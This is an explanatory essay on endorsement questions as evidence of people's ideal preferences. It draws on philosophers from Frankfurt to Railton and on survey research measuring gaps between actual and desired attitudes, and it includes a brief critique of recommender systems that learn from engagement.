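# Asking people what they want to want: endorsement questions as evidence about ideal preferences

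## What it means to want to want something

People often act on preferences that they say they would rather not have. Researchers and designers can use endorsement questions, in surveys, apps or conversation, to ask people whether they approve of a preference they act on. The answers may provide evidence about what people would want on reflection that a record of their behaviour lacks.

A hypothetical teacher, Ruth, goes to bed at eleven every night meaning to read a novel, but instead watches short clips on a video app until half past twelve. Nobody forces her. At midnight she would truthfully say that she wants to see the next clip, but she also wishes she didn't want to.

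Ruth's preference for clips over the novel is a first-order preference, meaning a preference between things or actions. Her wish to be rid of that preference is a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which first-order preferences to have or act on. Philosophers usually call this a second-order desire. The app's log shows that she picks the clips, and economists call a preference inferred from behaviour a revealed preference. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. It can be first-order, as when Ruth says that she likes cookery clips more than football clips.

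When Ruth's log suggests that she prefers the clips but her answer to an endorsement question favours the novel, her behaviour and endorsement diverge. Her answer is meant as evidence of her ideal preference, which is what she would want under the conditions a given theory treats as authoritative, such as calm reflection or full information. That evidence may be weak, so the divergence alone doesn't show that her answer is right and the log wrong. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the phrasing of a question can sway them. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. If Ruth loves her clips and only faintly wishes to be more bookish, her preference for the clips may deserve priority.

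*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five ordinary circumstances that tend to make what people do differ from their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and trade-offs between the present and the future. Passive choice applies to Ruth if her app starts the next clip automatically, because people tend to go along with defaults. At four companies discussed in the paper, 25 to 43 percent of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after being hired when they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent when the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out.

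What Ruth prefers can also depend on when she is choosing, as a numerical example adapted from Beshears and colleagues shows. Suppose that by putting the phone down she loses 4 units of enjoyment tonight and gains 6 units of rest tomorrow, and that she gives anything not immediate half its weight. At lunchtime both the loss and the gain are in the future, so she halves both, and stopping looks worthwhile (−2 + 3 = 1). At eleven that night the loss is immediate and counts in full, so stopping no longer looks worthwhile (−4 + 3 = −1) and she keeps watching. She therefore has two competing sets of revealed preferences, one for each time of day, and the calculation doesn't show which she endorses. She might side with her lunchtime plans, or she might think them priggish.

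### Frankfurt's distinction and his three addicts

The best-known account of siding with one's own desires comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Course notes from Pomona College set out its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. A person has a second-order volition when they also want that first-order desire to be their will.

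Frankfurt distinguishes second-order desires from second-order volitions with the example of a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them. The doctor wants to desire the drug but does not want to take it, and so has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Anyone who words an endorsement question has to choose whether to ask about having a desire or about being moved by it. Ruth could easily say no to "Do you wish you had no taste for clips?", since she enjoys them on the train and her pupils talk about little else. She could just as easily say yes to "Do you wish that taste didn't decide your nights?" A survey with only the first question would record her as content. Another difficulty is that Frankfurt's vocabulary is about desires, while most surveys are about preferences. As Franklin and colleagues note, a desire has a single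 object, while a preference compares alternatives. Ruth may have nothing against wanting clips and still wish she wanted the novel more, so a question should name the alternative.

The ordinary use of "want" is even looser. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reproduces Frankfurt's list of things that can be true of someone who "wants to" do something. They may be unaware of wanting it, believe that they do not want it, or also want to refrain from it. We therefore learn very little from the answer to "Do you want to watch clips?"

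Frankfurt then imagines three people with the same physical addiction:

- The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. He struggles against the craving and loses.
- The willing addict is glad of his craving. If it faded, he would do whatever he could to get it back.
- The wanton addict has no view of the matter. He may have conflicting desires, but he does not care which of them prevails.

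Frankfurt uses "wanton" for any creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He counts animals, young children and some adults as wantons. A wanton may still reason well about how to get what it wants.

All three men take the drug, so a list of doses would not distinguish them, but their answers to an endorsement question would. The unwilling addict would say that he does not stand behind his desire, and the willing addict would say that he does. The wanton has no answer, and he would be under pressure to make one up if the form offered only "yes" and "no". Many respondents are probably wantons about many of the things a survey might cover, such as their taste in crisps, so the options should include "I have never thought about it".

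Even that option leaves a difficulty, because the question itself may prompt people to start thinking about what they want. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents, and imagines that her frustration surfaces only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. On reflection, she finds that she wants to be a painter. Brown accepts that people construct some preferences only when asked about them. The lawyer may therefore be sincere in saying she wants to paint, even if she didn't have that preference before her colleague asked.

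Frankfurt's scheme also leaves open why second-order desires should be decisive, which is a well-known problem. Pomona College's notes raise the questions of why one should stop at the second level and whether a person might sometimes be freer in following the first-order desire. Ruth's wish to be a novel-reader could be snobbery that she picked up at university and would disown if she examined it honestly. According to Scanlon, a philosopher who reread Frankfurt's articles as a series, the later ones focus on which higher-order elements a person wholeheartedly identifies with. These problems are a reason for survey researchers to ask a follow-up question about the wish itself before giving it much weight.

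### Four questions that are easy to confuse with it

Several questions sound similar to an endorsement question but are about something else. Ruth could answer each one differently without contradicting herself.

| Kind of question | Wording | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Do you want your wish for clips to decide how you spend your nights? | No |
| Choice | At eleven tonight, which would you choose, the clips or the novel? | The clips |
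| Happiness | Which would give you a happier life? | About the same |
| Regret | Do you regret last night? | Only if I'm tired the next day |
| Morality | Is it wrong to watch them? | No, it harms nobody |

To answer the choice question, Ruth has to predict what she would choose, and she knows herself well enough to do so. An analyst who took her answer as an endorsement would only be relearning her revealed preference, more slowly than by observing her choices.

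Happiness is the substitute with the most research behind it. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver waiting room, a national sample of adults, and Cornell students. They described pairs of options, such as a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep and one that pays $140,000 and leaves time for six. Some respondents said which option they would choose and which would make them happier, while others answered only one of these questions. The two answers agreed 83 percent of the time on average, but agreement ranged from well below 50 percent to above 95 percent depending on the scenario, the group and the wording.

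The disagreements were partly systematic, as respondents were more likely to choose the option with more money than to predict that it would make them happier. Sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status also helped to explain choices after controlling for predicted happiness. The choices were hypothetical, so the study compares two kinds of survey answer rather than answers with behavior. It still shows that people distinguish what they would choose from what they think would make them happy, but neither answer shows whether they approve of the choice. Someone who chooses the $140,000 job and expects to be less happy in it may wish they cared less about money, or be proud of putting their family's income first.

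Questions about liking belong with the happiness question. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, found that people predicted their own ratings of unseen films better than recommender systems did, but this does not show whether those people want to have the taste in films that they have.

People feel regret after the fact, and it depends on how things turned out. If Ruth sleeps well after all, she may regret nothing and still wish that she had wanted the novel. Or, if she had stayed up until two on the phone with a friend in trouble, she might regret it all through the next day's lessons and still want to be someone who picks up. In *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!*, Lyngs, Binns and colleagues (2018) present the problem as a dialogue between executives at a fictional technology company who need a measure of what their users want. One proposes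 to minimise regret. A colleague objects that people might have regretted the alternative even more, and that those who regret nothing may not appreciate what they missed. The first executive calls his measure regret, but he would have users rate how closely their past activity matched what they would like their ideal selves to do. That is much closer to an endorsement question, and a user could give a low rating without feeling any regret.

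Ruth sees nothing morally wrong with clips, but she doesn't want them to control her. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* quotes Frankfurt's caveat that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance towards one's desires. A person can endorse a desire that they consider morally neutral, or even bad. But respondents may hear "Should you watch less?" as a question about duty and answer with what they take to be the respectable view.

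### Why it matters for systems that learn from behaviour

A recommender system that learns only from what people do has no record of whether they endorse doing it. Brown gives the example of a user who stops scrolling at a video for twelve seconds. The system logs the same pause whether the user enjoyed the video and wants more like it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hate-watched it, or looked up to talk to their spouse.

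Brown also reproduces a simplified version of a formula a platform might use to score a post for a given user. It adds 1 times the probability of a like, 3 times that of a comment, 10 times that of a share and 4 times the expected viewing time, then subtracts penalties for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait. Ruth seldom likes or shares anything, so her hour and a half counts mainly as viewing time, which raises a post's score. The penalties depend on the type of content, and nothing in the formula lowers the score because she wishes she had stopped.

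*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) presents a model that can be used to quantify the error. A user's reflective side decides whether to start watching, and their impulsive side decides how long to continue. In the simplest version, the user stops after each step with a fixed probability α, so sessions average 1/α steps, and the benefit to the user does not depend on session length. Suppose that α is 0.2 for cookery clips and 0.02 for clips of people quarrelling, and that Ruth benefits equally from both. She will watch an average of 5 steps of cookery and 50 of quarrels, so a system that measures preference by viewing time will rate the quarrels ten times as highly. In this model, her decision to start is still evidence of her considered wishes. That assumption fits people who open an app on purpose and then lose track of time. It fits Ruth less well,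 because she had meant to read and may not endorse opening the app either.

The error can also reinforce itself. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems that optimise for clicks and viewing time come to model the reactions. What these systems then show people shapes their later behaviour, which becomes new data for the systems. In Ruth's case, the app would use data from her bad nights in ways that lead to more of them.

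The problem also arises outside recommender systems. Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's goals from their actions, commonly assuming that people choose well apart from random errors. Lyngs and colleagues note that a model of this kind may conclude that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke. Asking the smoker is the obvious remedy, but a system that treated every answer as an order would make the opposite mistake and take away pleasures that people are only mildly embarrassed by.

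### The steps of an elicitation

Someone who runs an elicitation, or judges one, faces a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

1. Choose the target. Decide which account of ideal preference the answer should be evidence of, because what Ruth would want after calm reflection may not be what she would want with full information.
2. Choose the form of the question. One option is to ask for two ratings, of how much people want something and how much they wish they wanted it. Another is to ask them to endorse a rule and then show them where they broke it.
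3. Decide whether the answer should cost anything. Ruth's "no" is more convincing if she accepts a commitment device, an arrangement by which she restricts or penalises her own later choices, such as a lock on the app at eleven.
4. Choose the moment, which for Ruth could be lunchtime, midnight or the morning after, and choose between a single question and a conversation.
5. Check for pressure. Some answers reflect a guess at what the asker wants to hear (a demand effect), and control items, questions that few people should agree with, help to expose respondents who agree with anything.
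6. Work out how much the answer adds to what behaviour already shows.
7. Decide what an AI system may do on the strength of the answer, from reminding Ruth of the time to changing what it recommends to her.

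## Deciding what the answer should be evidence of

Whether Ruth's "no" is evidence of her ideal preference depends on what an ideal preference is, which philosophers and economists disagree about. It might be the desire she identifies with, or what she judges worth doing. It might be what she would desire to desire if she could fully imagine the alternatives, or what a perfectly informed version of her would want her to want. Some behavioural economists would accept whatever leaves her better off by her own judgement. These often coincide, but each requires a different question, and an answer that is good evidence of one can be poor evidence of another.

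### Identifying with a desire, or valuing its object

On Frankfurt's account, Ruth identifies with a desire when she wants it to be the one that moves her, so the matching question is whether she wants her taste for clips to win. But her wish for the novel to win is also only a desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, points out that a person could be a wanton about second-order desires too. Ruth might want the novel to win, also want to be a relaxed person who lets the clips win, and not care which wish prevails. A third-order desire could decide between them, but she might be just as indifferent to that one, and the same problem arises at every higher level.

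Frankfurt foresaw this regress and replied that when someone identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment extends to all possible higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson finds this arbitrary if it only means refusing to consider higher-order desires. If the commitment does have some special force, then the commitment matters rather than the level of the desire, and people can commit themselves directly to actions instead of to desires, as Ruth would if she resolved to read.

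The regress is less of a worry in a survey than in a theory, because few respondents are likely to have views about their third-order desires. A more important objection is that, even if everyone's desires stopped at the second level, it is unclear why one desire should outrank another because it is about a desire. Watson argues that adding second-order desires to a conflict only serves "to increase the number of contenders". Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Smith, who holds that those who follow Hume in basing reasons for action on desires have no grounds for siding with a second-order desire over whichever desire is stronger.

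Watson himself thinks that some wants have authority because they come from a judgement about what is good. He calls this valuing, and contrasts it with desires that come from, for example, hunger or anger, which can persist whatever the person thinks of the thing desired. A squash player who is losing humiliatingly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no good at all in the injury. More often, people see some value in what they desire but desire it out of proportion to that value, as Ruth may with her clips. Watson suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that they would put forward, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as defining a good and defensible life.

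To find out what Ruth values, a researcher need not ask about her desires. Watson thinks that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that the reasons they find are also reasons for wanting the desire to pursue it to prevail. The researcher could therefore ask "Which is the better way to spend the hour before bed?" and then ask why. The second question is needed because a value and a mere desire can have the same object. Ruth might favour the novel because a good one stays with her for weeks, or only because her mother brought her up to think screens vulgar. Watson notes that upbringing can leave people with an aversion, such as one to divorce, that they express in moral language even though their own judgement no longer supports it.

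Two of his examples suggest a follow-up question. A man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life may still regard giving up sex as a loss, whereas a man who believes his sexual desires are the devil's work thinks he loses nothing. A researcher could ask Ruth whether she would lose anything if she woke up tomorrow with no taste for clips. If she says yes, she probably wants fewer clips rather than none, and a designer who removed them all would be going further than she wants.

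Valuing has problems of its own. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise the question of what it is to value something rather than desire it, and add that if valuing were just second-order desire, as the philosopher David Lewis held, Watson's account and Frankfurt's would converge again. According to Metapsychology's review of *Agency and Answerability*, a collection of Watson's essays, Frankfurt complained that Watson made human agency too evaluative, because people do not always need to assess their desires. The review also says Watson distinguishes what people care about from what they value. Ruth might care a great deal about swapping silly clips with her sister without ever having judged it worthwhile, and a question about what is worth doing could miss how much she cares about it.

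### Correcting for what people don't know

Ruth's judgement may also rest on a mistake. Perhaps she remembers reading until midnight as a student and forgets that she now has to teach at half past eight. Lewis and the philosopher Peter Railton both allow for such mistakes when defining the target, but they correct for different things.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1989) starts from a schema on which values are exactly those things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, and conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel notes that this requires a completely accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Lewis called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles" (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). It is subjective because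 value depends on our attitudes, but our beliefs about value can still be false. Ruth could therefore be wrong about her own values, and her answer is fallible evidence of them.

For Ruth's answer to be evidence of what Lewis describes, she would need to picture both evenings in detail, including the duller chapters of the novel and the alarm the next morning, before saying which she wants to want. Statistics about sleep would be worth giving her only if they helped her imagine how she would feel.

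Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an improved version of an actual person, A. This improved version, A+, has complete and vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and makes no errors in working out how to achieve ends. Something is good for A if it satisfies what A+ would want to want were he in A's place. Railton does not use what A+ wants for himself, because their situations differ. For example, A may need a great deal of information that A+ already has.

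Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell this by introspection, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, even knowing how little he would enjoy them. An endorsement question would not have helped, because Lonnie might have endorsed his craving wholeheartedly. If researchers want to learn about the kind of preference Railton describes, an answer from someone who lacks the relevant facts is weak evidence, and they have to supply the facts or get them from somebody else.

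In return, the researcher can check the answers against well-being, because Railton expects the wants that A+ would choose for A to correlate well with A's physical and psychological well-being. He compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same state who happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up. If people who said they wanted to read more did so for a month and felt no better, that would be some evidence against their answers as reports of what A+ would choose for them to want. It would hardly bear on whether they had correctly reported which desire they identified with.

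#### Doubts about the fully informed self

Several philosophers have doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the way Railton's definition requires. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser comparing all the first kisses a person might have would need to know what each would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. After experiencing many of them, the adviser could no longer experience another in that way. Similarly, an adviser who knows every plot could not tell from experience what it would be like for Ruth to read a detective novel without knowing who did it.

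Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the judgements of our fully informed selves lack normative authority for us, according to Beaulieu's (1997) thesis on the debate. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains that she thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Ruth could reasonably ask why she should defer to someone who has sampled thousands of lives and come to find novels tedious. Rosati also argues that full-information accounts identify people with their current motives. Because someone's ideals may conflict with those motives, she thinks these accounts handle the question of what kind of person to be badly. This objection is serious here because endorsement questions are about exactly such conflicts.

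Beaulieu replies that personal ideals are themselves part of a person's motives, so an informed Ruth would start out with both the wish to be a reader and the taste for clips. Railton offers a psychological defence. If Ruth became vividly convinced that, with full information, she would want herself not to want the clips, she would presumably feel this as a reason against watching them, even though logic alone would not compel her to. Both replies work better for small corrections than for large ones. Ruth has good reason to listen to a version of herself who has tried a month of early nights, but it is much less clear that she should listen to one who knows everything.

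Another objection is that there may be no good reason to correct people's desires. David Enoch argued that we change a watch's battery because there is a correct time that does not depend on the watch. If Ruth's desires are what make things good for her, there is no independent fact for better-informed desires to track, so improving them looks like a way of getting answers the theorist already favours. Sobel's 2009 article replies to Enoch that a desire based on a false picture of an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option as it really is. He compares correcting desires to running a careful ice cream tasting, where the organisers cleanse people's palates and vary the order of the flavours without needing to know in advance which will win. Despite his earlier criticisms of informed-desire accounts, he still considers them the most plausible on offer. Zhuang (2025) notes in *An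 Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that others, such as Lin, see no need for idealisation in an account of welfare.

Sobel's reply gives researchers a workable rule for deciding what to tell respondents. They should provide information that helps people forecast what each option would be like for them, and distrust any item they would leave out if it pushed answers the other way. The order of the information may matter too. Railton suggests that we might work out what A+ would want by making a series of limited changes to A's beliefs, but concedes that this works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls a big "if".

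Researchers also have to choose the conditions under which people reflect. Franklin and colleagues argue that even requirements such as calm, full information and plenty of time are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. If Ruth is one of them, a quiet questionnaire at lunchtime will favour a side of her that she trusts less. It would be fairer to find out which of her moods she trusts before treating the calm one as the ideal.

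### Better off by one's own judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein avoid much of this in *Nudge* (2008), their book on steering people's choices without removing options. Their test is whether the steering makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Franklin and colleagues describe the approach as guiding people in light of their goals rather than changing those goals. The matching question for Ruth is whether her life would go better, by her own standards, if the app stopped at eleven, and she can answer it without having any view about her desires.

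The test doesn't specify when Ruth should judge. After a month of early nights, she might be glad of the change, but after a month of the app playing clips until two, she might have come to like that too. If an intervention changes the standards people judge it by, their later approval is weak evidence that it met the standards they had before. A researcher can limit the problem by asking before and after the change and treating any shift in the answers as a separate finding.

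"Better off" is also narrower than "what I want". Sobel notes that theorists who base welfare on desires usually count only some of a person's desires, partly to allow for informed self-sacrifice. Someone who spends every weekend caring for a difficult uncle may say that she is worse off for it but that she wouldn't want to want anything else.

### If there is no inner rational agent

All these targets can make it seem that Ruth already has an ideal preference, and that a good enough question will bring it out. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised a version of this idea in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argued that behavioural economists often treat a choice as the product of a true preference and a psychological error, and try to recover the preference by removing the error. This amounts to picturing a person as a perfectly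 rational agent trapped inside an error-prone psychological shell. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden saw no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

A cafeteria customer might take cake when cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when fruit is there. We can call one of these choices a mistake only if she has a preference between cake and fruit that does not depend on the display. She may not have one, since even a customer with perfect information and flawless logic might feel more like cake when she sees it first.

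Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that, without normative assumptions, one cannot learn both how rational a person is and what they prefer from their behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that favouring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because it cannot rule out even the absurd hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences.

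Asking people directly has a similar weakness. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that people often assemble their preferences on the spot. People express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. They look more favourably on a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. The wording and order of survey questions also affect answers systematically. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference helps to shape it. Railton had already granted that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect them. Ruth's "no" may therefore be as much a product of circumstances as her tap on the next clip.

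If these critics are right, an endorsement answer doesn't reveal a hidden, complete ranking, and nobody should use it to "correct" the log towards one. It could still be evidence of several things.

- **What the person is prepared to defend.** Watson's target survives the criticism fairly well, because it never required a complete ranking. He says that it is something of a fiction that most people have coherent life plans, and looks instead to the long-term aims and principles that they are willing to defend. People can have these on some subjects and not on others.
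- **The materials from which they build preferences.** Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. If so, Ruth's explanation of her answer may be more informative than the answer. She might change her mind about the clips from one day to the next and give the same reasons each time, such as wanting to be fresh for her pupils.
- **A longer-term commitment.** Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants and practical goals from commitments tied to a person's identity, and from abstract values. They cite research suggesting that identity commitments persist and guide behaviour across situations. An answer that draws on one is more likely to hold next month than an answer about tonight's mood.
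- **Permission.** If Ruth says "Stop me at eleven", she has given an instruction, and it can be valid even if she had no view a minute earlier. What matters then is whether she understood what she was agreeing to and was free to refuse.

Researchers can find out which answers are too fragile to count as any of these, except perhaps permission, by reversing the order of the options or describing them differently. They can give the different versions to different people, or to the same people some weeks apart. If most answers change with the wording, the survey has measured the effect of its wording. It also makes sense to ask how settled people's views are. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's later preferences most often when those preferences were already weak or uncertain, and the same may well be true of answering a question.

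### The targets applied to a lapsed vegetarian

Callum, a hypothetical lapsed vegetarian, gave up meat at twenty for the animals' sake and started eating it again at thirty-one. He now eats chicken most days. He has stopped fighting his appetite and likes being someone who eats whatever his family serves, but he still thinks the way farmers keep hens is indefensible. The designers of a meal-planning app want to know whether he endorses his preference for chicken.

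| Target | Question | Callum's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The desire he identifies with (Frankfurt) | When you feel like chicken, do you want that desire to decide what you eat? | Yes, I've made my peace with it |
| What he values (Watson) | Whatever you feel like eating, which diet do you think is more worth following, and why? | A vegetarian one, because I can't defend what happens to the hens |
| What he would desire to desire (Lewis) | Picture a day in a hen shed, then Sunday lunch at your mother's, in as much detail as you can. Which diet do you want to want? | The vegetarian one, and I wish I didn't like chicken at all |
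| What his informed self would want him to want (Railton) | If you knew everything about your health and how you'd cope with each diet, what would you want yourself, as you are now, to aim for? | Probably meat, because I was always tired without it |
| Being better off by his own judgement (Thaler and Sunstein) | By your own standards, is your life better or worse since you went back to meat? | Better |

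Callum's answer to Railton's question is the one most likely to be wrong. Suppose he was tired because he was low in iron, which he never had checked, and tablets would have fixed that. Suppose he has also abandoned every strict diet he ever tried. His informed self would know both facts, and might want him to aim for vegetarian food and iron tablets during the week and chicken at his mother's on Sundays. Callum didn't think of that, and rewording the question wouldn't have led him to it, because he needed a blood test and a reminder of how his earlier diets had ended.

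The question about being better off has a different fault. Callum can answer it accurately, but its wording could lead him to leave out the hens, and he gave up meat for their sake. The question would suit an app that aims only to improve his health and energy. If the app aims to help him live by his principles, Watson's question fits better, and the designers could also ask whether he would lose anything if he stopped liking chicken. If he would, they might look for vegetarian dishes that taste similar.

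Whichever question the designers choose, they should record its wording next to the answer. A database entry that reads "endorses eating meat: yes" would match what Callum said about his desires and his well-being but contradict what he said about his values.

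## Asking for two ratings: what people want and what they wish they wanted

The simplest way to ask an endorsement question is to have people rate the same thing twice, once for how much they want it and once for how much they would like to want it, and subtract the first rating from the second. Suppose Ruth rates her options for the evening from −4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly in favour). She gives the clips +3 for what she wants and −1 for what she would like to want, a gap of −4. She gives the novel +1 and +3, a gap of +2. Each gap shows whether she would like to want that option more or less, and by how much. A researcher who asked only about the clips would learn that she would like to want them less, but not that she would like to prefer the novel.

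Each pair of ratings takes a few seconds to collect, and a recommender system can learn to predict both. The method's weak points are the wording of the second question and subtracting one rating from the other.

### Wording the second question

Most of the research comes from social psychologists who study desired attitudes, the evaluations that people wish they held. DeMarree, Wheeler and colleagues (2014) describe a typical study in *Wanting other attitudes*. They told respondents that people's attitudes sometimes differ from the ones they would like to have and sometimes don't. They then asked for the attitude each person "ACTUALLY" had, the one they would "IDEALLY" like to have, and the one they felt they "SHOULD or OUGHT" to hold. Wheeler and DeMarree (2019) explain in *Prevalence, antecedents and consequences of actual‒desired attitude discrepancies* that telling respondents there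 may be no difference reduces the pressure to report one.

Researchers often average the ideal and ought ratings into a single "desired" rating because the two usually behave alike, but sometimes they differ. In *On the pursuit of desired attitudes*, DeMarree, Clark and colleagues (2017) asked 112 Ohio State undergraduates about McDonald's and how likely they were to eat there in the next month. With all three ratings in one regression, each extra point on the ideal rating predicted a likelihood 0.38 points higher on the nine-point scale, while each extra point on the ought rating predicted one 0.23 points lower. The researchers had not expected the negative relationship, and suggest that the students may have been reacting against what they thought society expected of them. That may read too much into the result, since the ought rating predicted almost nothing when the ideal rating was left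 out of the regression. But the average of the two ratings was not a significant predictor either, so averaging would have hidden the ideal rating's relationship with likelihood. It is safer to ask about "should" separately, or not to ask about it at all.

Three everyday wordings look interchangeable and are not:

- **"How much would you ideally want to read the novel tonight?"** Ruth may imagine a better evening, with no marking to do and no early start, and answer 90 out of 100. She would then be reporting a first-order preference for more favourable circumstances. She need not disapprove of wanting clips on the tired evenings she really has.
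- **"I wish I wanted to read the novel more than I do."** This is about the preference itself, and comes closest to what Lewis called desiring to desire. But the comparison with her present preference is already in the sentence. Someone who loves novels and is glad of it would disagree, and so would someone who is bored by novels and glad of that. The answer is itself a measure of the gap, so a researcher who subtracted the actual rating from it would be counting that rating twice.
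- **"I wish I read the novel."** This is about conduct. Ruth might agree because her book group meets on Thursday, and be perfectly happy to dislike every page. Frankfurt's doctor, who wanted to feel the craving but not to take the drug, would have the opposite pattern.

The difference matters to a designer. If Ruth wishes only that she read more, a reminder at eleven might be all she needs, but if she wishes she wanted to read more, the app could try suggesting novels that are more fun.

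A desired attitude is not always a meta-preference, because many of the psychologists' questions are about things people evaluate without choosing between them, such as Hillary Clinton or the war in Iraq.

### Measuring the gap

Some studies replace the paired scales with a branching question. People report their attitude, then say whether they would like a different one and, if so, in which direction and by how much. This lets someone who already rates exercise 9 out of 9 report wanting to like it more, which paired scales don't allow.

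Findings conflict about which method works better, even when they come from the same researchers. In the 2017 paper, DeMarree and colleagues used both methods with the same 105 students. The branching answers didn't predict which articles the students wanted to read, but the paired ratings did. The "actual" attitude that students gave in the branching format also partly tracked the ideal rating they gave on the paired scales. Perhaps people who don't know a second question is coming mix some of what they would like to feel into their first answer. Yet Wheeler and DeMarree say preliminary research favours the branching question as a predictor. Vaughan-Johnston, Fabrigar and colleagues (2023), in *Desired attitudes guide actual attitude change*, got similar results from both methods, with correlations between the two of 0.69 and 0.65 in two student samples. Until someone settles the matter,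 it seems sensible to tell people about both questions before they answer the first, and to choose the method before seeing the data.

The gap between two ratings is usually less reliable than either rating, because subtraction removes what they share and leaves the errors in both. If the two ratings have equal variance, each has reliability r, and they correlate at c, the reliability of the gap is (r − c)/(1 − c). In the 2017 paper's study of 163 students' attitudes to the death penalty, the actual and desired ratings had reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.95 and correlated at 0.84, which gives a reliability of about 0.65 for the gap. In the paper's study of attitudes to coffee, the reliabilities were 0.82 and 0.80 and the correlation was 0.63, which gives about 0.49. About half of the variation in that gap would then be noise, even though each rating averaged three items. A gap between two single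 ratings, like Ruth's, is probably noisier still, so it would be rash to change her recommendations based on one gap.

The gap can also be mostly the reverse of the actual rating. If everyone wishes they loved exercise, the people with large gaps are those who like it least. Among 133 Stanford students in the 2014 paper, the gap for exercise correlated at −0.60 with the actual attitude. A researcher who uses the gap as a predictor assumes that the desired rating (D) and the actual rating (A) have equal and opposite effects, because b(D − A) equals bD − bA. The gap will seem to predict the outcome even if only the actual rating matters. Entering the two ratings and their product as separate predictors avoids this.

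### How common the gaps are

Across the topics Wheeler and DeMarree have studied, the share of people reporting a gap ranges from 16 percent, for attitudes to nudity, to 77 percent, for college students' attitudes to exams. The median is nearly 50 percent.

The most detailed figures come from 105 Ohio State undergraduates who rated ten topics for DeMarree and colleagues. They reported a gap between their actual and desired attitudes 53 percent of the time, ranging from 39 percent for exercise to 67 percent for themselves. The average gap, counting those who had none, was about one point on a nine-point scale. When there was a gap, the desired attitude was more positive than the actual one 70 percent of the time. Nearly everyone with a gap on themselves, exercise or African Americans wanted to be more positive, while about 70 percent of those with a gap on Walmart or abortion wanted to be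 more negative. In 62 percent of cases the desired attitude was on the same side of neutral as the actual one, so people mostly wanted a stronger or weaker version of the attitude they had. This is a milder conflict than that of Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

These percentages depend heavily on the method and the sample. With the same branching question about exercise, 50 percent of one Stanford sample wanted a different attitude, but only 29 percent of another did. In the coffee study, 79 percent of 168 students had a gap between their actual and desired attitudes, but they rated each attitude on three scales, and a difference of a third of a point was enough to count. To estimate prevalence, researchers could ask for the actual rating twice, a few minutes apart, and measure how often the two answers differ. Only gaps above that rate would be worth explaining.

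In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. The study cannot show how common this gap is, because the researchers screened out people without it. They wanted to know how people with the gap made sense of it.

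### Conflict and intentions

If the gap between the two ratings is more than noise, people with larger gaps should feel more conflicted. DeMarree and colleagues asked respondents how much indecision, confusion or conflict they felt about each topic, on nine-point scales. In the first Stanford sample, each extra point of gap in attitudes to exercise went with 0.58 of a point more conflict. The figure was 0.37 across the ten topics at Ohio State, and 0.46 among 122 students asked about safe sex. All three analyses controlled for how far people had both good and bad feelings about the topic, which is the usual explanation for feeling torn. The safe-sex analysis also controlled for disagreement with a partner.

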